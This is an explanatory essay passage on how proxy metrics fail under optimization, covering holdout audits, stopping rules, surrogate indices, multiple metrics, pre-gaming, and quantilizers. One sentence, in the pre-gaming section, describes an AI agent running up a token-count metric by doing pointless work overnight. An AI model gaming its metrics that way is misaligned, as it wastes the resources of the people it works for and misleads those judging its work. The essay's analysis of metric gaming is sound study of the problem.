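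### Keeping the audit out of the tuning

Measured outcomes are valuable for tuning, as with the thermostat whose software learned from an accurate thermometer. But the cases used to tune a system can't also give an unbiased estimate of how well it works.

Suppose an engineer tests 100 versions of a system on 400 cases each, and every version has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best one will be about 56 per cent on average, and the engineer will think she has gained six points. On another 400 cases, the same version would probably score about 50 per cent. This is regressional Goodhart, and it happens even when every outcome is recorded perfectly.

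The usual protection is to divide the outcomes in two, tune on one part and set the other aside until the system is ready. The reserved cases then can't help to improve the system, which matters when each one takes a doctor an hour to assess. The protection also weakens if the engineer checks the reserved cases, changes the system and checks again, because she is then tuning on them too, though more slowly. She needs fresh cases from time to time, and someone else should hold them.

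### Deciding when to stop

CAST's researchers used their power to stop the treatment when deaths mounted. The Australian tribunals could cancel a debt calculated by averaging, but they could not end the use of the formula.

A stopping rule works best if people agree on it before they see the results, when nobody has a rising score to defend. The rule might be to return to an earlier version whenever the proxy has risen and the audited outcome has fallen. But both audits vary by chance, and the margin of error on the difference between two audits of 400 cases each is about 7 points, so a fall from 50 to 46 per cent could easily be luck. Each audit would need about 2,100 cases for a three-point fall to exceed the margin. Checking the same cases under both versions usually requires fewer, because differences between cases no longer add to the noise.

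Frequent checks bring false alarms. If each monthly audit has a 5 per cent chance of raising one, and the audits are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Requiring two bad audits in a row makes false alarms much rarer but lets a real decline continue for another month, which is worse than a false alarm when the harm is death.

Stopping also helps little if outcomes arrive late, since a lender may have made three years of bad loans before the first audit shows a problem.

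### Combining short-term measures

In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang suggest combining several early measures to predict an outcome that is years away. An analyst fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures, using older records that contain both. She then applies the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

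For example, older records might show that the percentage of the next nine years a person spends in work is best predicted by

20 + 25 × (in work at 6 months) + 35 × (in work at 18 months)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a training programme raises employment from 40 to 50 per cent at 6 months and from 48 to 52 per cent at 18 months, its predicted effect is 25 × 0.10 + 35 × 0.04 = 3.9 percentage points over the nine years.

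Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California for which they already knew the nine-year outcomes. Employment records from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one made from the nine-year outcomes, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller.

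The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the programme has no long-term effect that the early measures miss, which is Prentice's second condition applied to the whole set of measures. Several measures are more likely to meet this condition than one, because each can pick up a different route from the programme to the outcome. But a set of heart recordings would not have saved the CAST patients if none of them reflected what the drugs did to the heart. The second assumption is that early and late results are related in the same way in the old records and in the new experiment. That relationship can change when better treatments arrive, as the bowel cancer surrogate shows.

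The index is safest for judging programmes that were not designed to raise it. If the agency pays trainers for a high index, they can raise it by placing people in any job that lasts until the 18-month check. The formula would then keep predicting long careers even if those jobs end in month 19. The agency can detect this only if it keeps collecting the nine-year outcomes, which it may be tempted to stop doing once it has the index.

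### Using several metrics, and changing them

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics instead of one, along with accounts from the people affected. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses on billable hours and replaced them with seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring, that are harder to game as a set than hours alone.

Manheim explains part of the benefit of adding metrics with the example of a school whose score is half reading and half arithmetic. Science, art and sport don't count towards the score, so even a rough measure of them would reduce the pressure to cut them. But extra metrics help only if they fail in different ways. Testing pupils in five subjects instead of two doesn't address cheating if they can cheat in all five.

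Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining the metrics into one score. Manheim is more willing to combine them, partly because doing so can be a workable compromise between people who disagree about the goal. Setting a bonus or ranking people requires a single result, so somebody eventually has to weigh mentoring against hours, as Facebook had to weigh comments against likes. Keeping the metrics separate until then at least lets people see when one has risen while another has fallen.

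An organisation can also make its metrics harder to predict. Suppose it has five and draws one at random each year to decide bonuses. Someone who spends a month gaming one metric to gain £1,000 now gains only £200 on average, which may not be worth a month's work. Manheim also discusses keeping the metrics secret, or choosing them after the work is done. All three methods can seem unfair, because people can't tell in advance what will count. He suggests publishing a full list of possible metrics beforehand and having an outsider choose which ones will count. Secret metrics can also leak, since people can work out from this year's bonuses what the organisation was measuring.

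Before adopting a metric, its designers can also imagine how they would cheat it. Manheim calls this pre-gaming, and it takes only an afternoon. An Amazon manager who had tried it with token counts would probably have seen that an AI agent could run up the count by doing pointless work all night.

### When the audit becomes the target

A good audit attracts attention, and people may start to reward whoever does well on it. Manheim's example is England's phonics check, in which six-year-olds read words aloud to a teacher. It was meant to pick out children who needed help with reading, but it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

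The teachers who give the check also mark it. In its first two years they knew in advance that the pass mark was 32 out of 40, and far more children scored 32 than 31. In 2014 the government withheld the mark until schools had finished, which sharply reduced the spike at 32. Schools could still spend more time practising for the check.

If an audit exists to find faults in a system, nobody's pay or reputation should rise with a good result. That is hard to maintain because the people who pay for an audit usually want to use its results. Separate auditors, unannounced cases and questions that change from year to year all slow the decline in the audit's ability to find faults, but they also cost more and make it harder to compare one year with the next.

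### When nobody can record the outcome

No audit can settle whether a school has made its pupils good citizens, or whether a feed has made public debate wiser, but people can still limit how hard they optimize for the proxy. The simplest limit is a threshold. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus for reaching a target has less reason to pester customers after that. But people also aim for thresholds. Manheim cites a rule that capped the hours airline crews could work, after which airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

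Thomas and Uminsky mention a more formal limit for AI systems, the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the collection has 1,000 actions, and the one with the highest score would be a disaster. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will choose it every time, while a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 100 will choose it 1 per cent of the time.

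If a system chooses at random from the top tenth of ordinary actions, as ranked by the proxy, each action becomes at most ten times as likely as before. The expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold, however wrong the proxy is. But when the proxy is right, the system passes over the best action 99 times in 100. The guarantee also helps little if ordinary actions are already dangerous, or if a system repeats its choice millions of times a day. Like a threshold, this method limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't show whether the proxy is bad.

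Appeals can reveal some of the cases where a proxy gives the wrong result. The person a decision affects often has information the system lacks, such as which months she worked, and she may notice a kind of error that no auditor thought to look for. To use what she knows in an appeal, she needs an explanation of the decision, which Robodebt's notices didn't give. Somebody also has to pass successful appeals on to whoever can change the rule.

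Appeals are a poor way to estimate how often a system is wrong. A system might make 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are too harsh and 10,000 too lenient. If 5 per cent of the people treated too harshly appeal and all of them win, the organisation overturns 500 decisions and can report an error rate of 0.5 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. People who benefit from a mistake are unlikely to appeal, and those with the least time, money or confidence may not appeal either. Closely reviewing a random sample of decisions would give a much better estimate wherever careful people can agree on the right decision.

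The last safeguard is to treat the number as provisional. Its designers can publish the weights and the reasons for them, and commit to a date for reconsidering both. Manheim recommends a fixed schedule, along with events that trigger an earlier review. The date matters because a review that anyone can postpone may never happen, as England's council tax shows. However, published weights are easier to game, and results from a new formula can't be compared with those from earlier years unless someone calculates the number both ways for a while.

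Open revision lets people object to a proxy and correct the faults they can recognise, and can make it more legitimate, but it can't replace measuring the outcome. Without that measurement, a school authority could publish its formula for good teaching, hear every objection and revise the weights every five years, and still not know whether the latest version was better than the first at identifying good teachers.
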